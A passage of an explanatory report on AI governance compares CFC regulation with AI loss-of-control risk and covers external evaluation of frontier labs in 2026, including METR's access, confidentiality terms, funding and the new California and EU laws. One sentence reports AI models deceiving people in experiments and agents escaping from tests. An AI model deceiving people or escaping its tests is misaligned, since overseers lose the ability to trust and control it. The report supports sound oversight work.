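| Deliberate attacks using AI | None of the environmental cases; nuclear technology and encryption are closer | Attackers adapt to whatever defences people build |

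The comparison between CFCs and loss of control of AI is the most important and the most disputable. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland could explain each step by which CFCs from spray cans would damage the ozone layer, and other laboratories could check their explanation. Researchers have seen AI models deceive people in experiments, and agents have escaped from tests, but researchers have not agreed on how such behaviour would lead to a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk speculative, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. The same was true of ozone loss in 1974, and several governments banned most CFC aerosols before the question was settled. Cheap substitutes for CFCs in spray cans were available, whereas a company told to stop developing a frontier model has nothing comparable to switch to.

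### Outside assessment by late 2026

AI companies have given outsiders much more access in 2026 than before, mostly by choice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already said that independent assessments help to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. Much of the work has gone to METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside companies.

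Reviews of this kind can affect what a company says. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its assessment of part of an Anthropic risk report. The second version took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make.

The terms were less favourable when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published, though METR disclosed these terms at the top of the page. In the 1920s, the Ethyl Corporation had a similar right to approve what the Bureau of Mines published about its tests of leaded petrol.

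Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced better terms. Six METR staff now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. According to Sizov, the company can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

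Anthropic's arrangement meets part of what Casper and colleagues and the California group asked for. The assessors can see material that no outsider could obtain before, and they can report what they find. But both groups wanted assessment to depend on more than a company's goodwill. Casper and colleagues want the law to require it. The California group wants assessors to have no commercial or contractual ties to developers. It also wants legal protection for the thousands of independent researchers who might test models without an invitation, which companies' terms of service often forbid.

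Funding is another weak point. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. There are also no agreed standards for these evaluations yet. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

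Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The objection about authority is sound, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot dismiss its examiners. The access could still be useful, since Kehoe's critics would have learned a great deal from six independent scientists in his laboratory with the right to publish.

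Governments have started to add legal requirements. A California law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. These developers must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators helped assess a new model, though the law doesn't require them to use any. The EU's AI Act goes further, and since August 2026 it has allowed the European Commission to evaluate the most broadly capable models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, even without the developer's consent.
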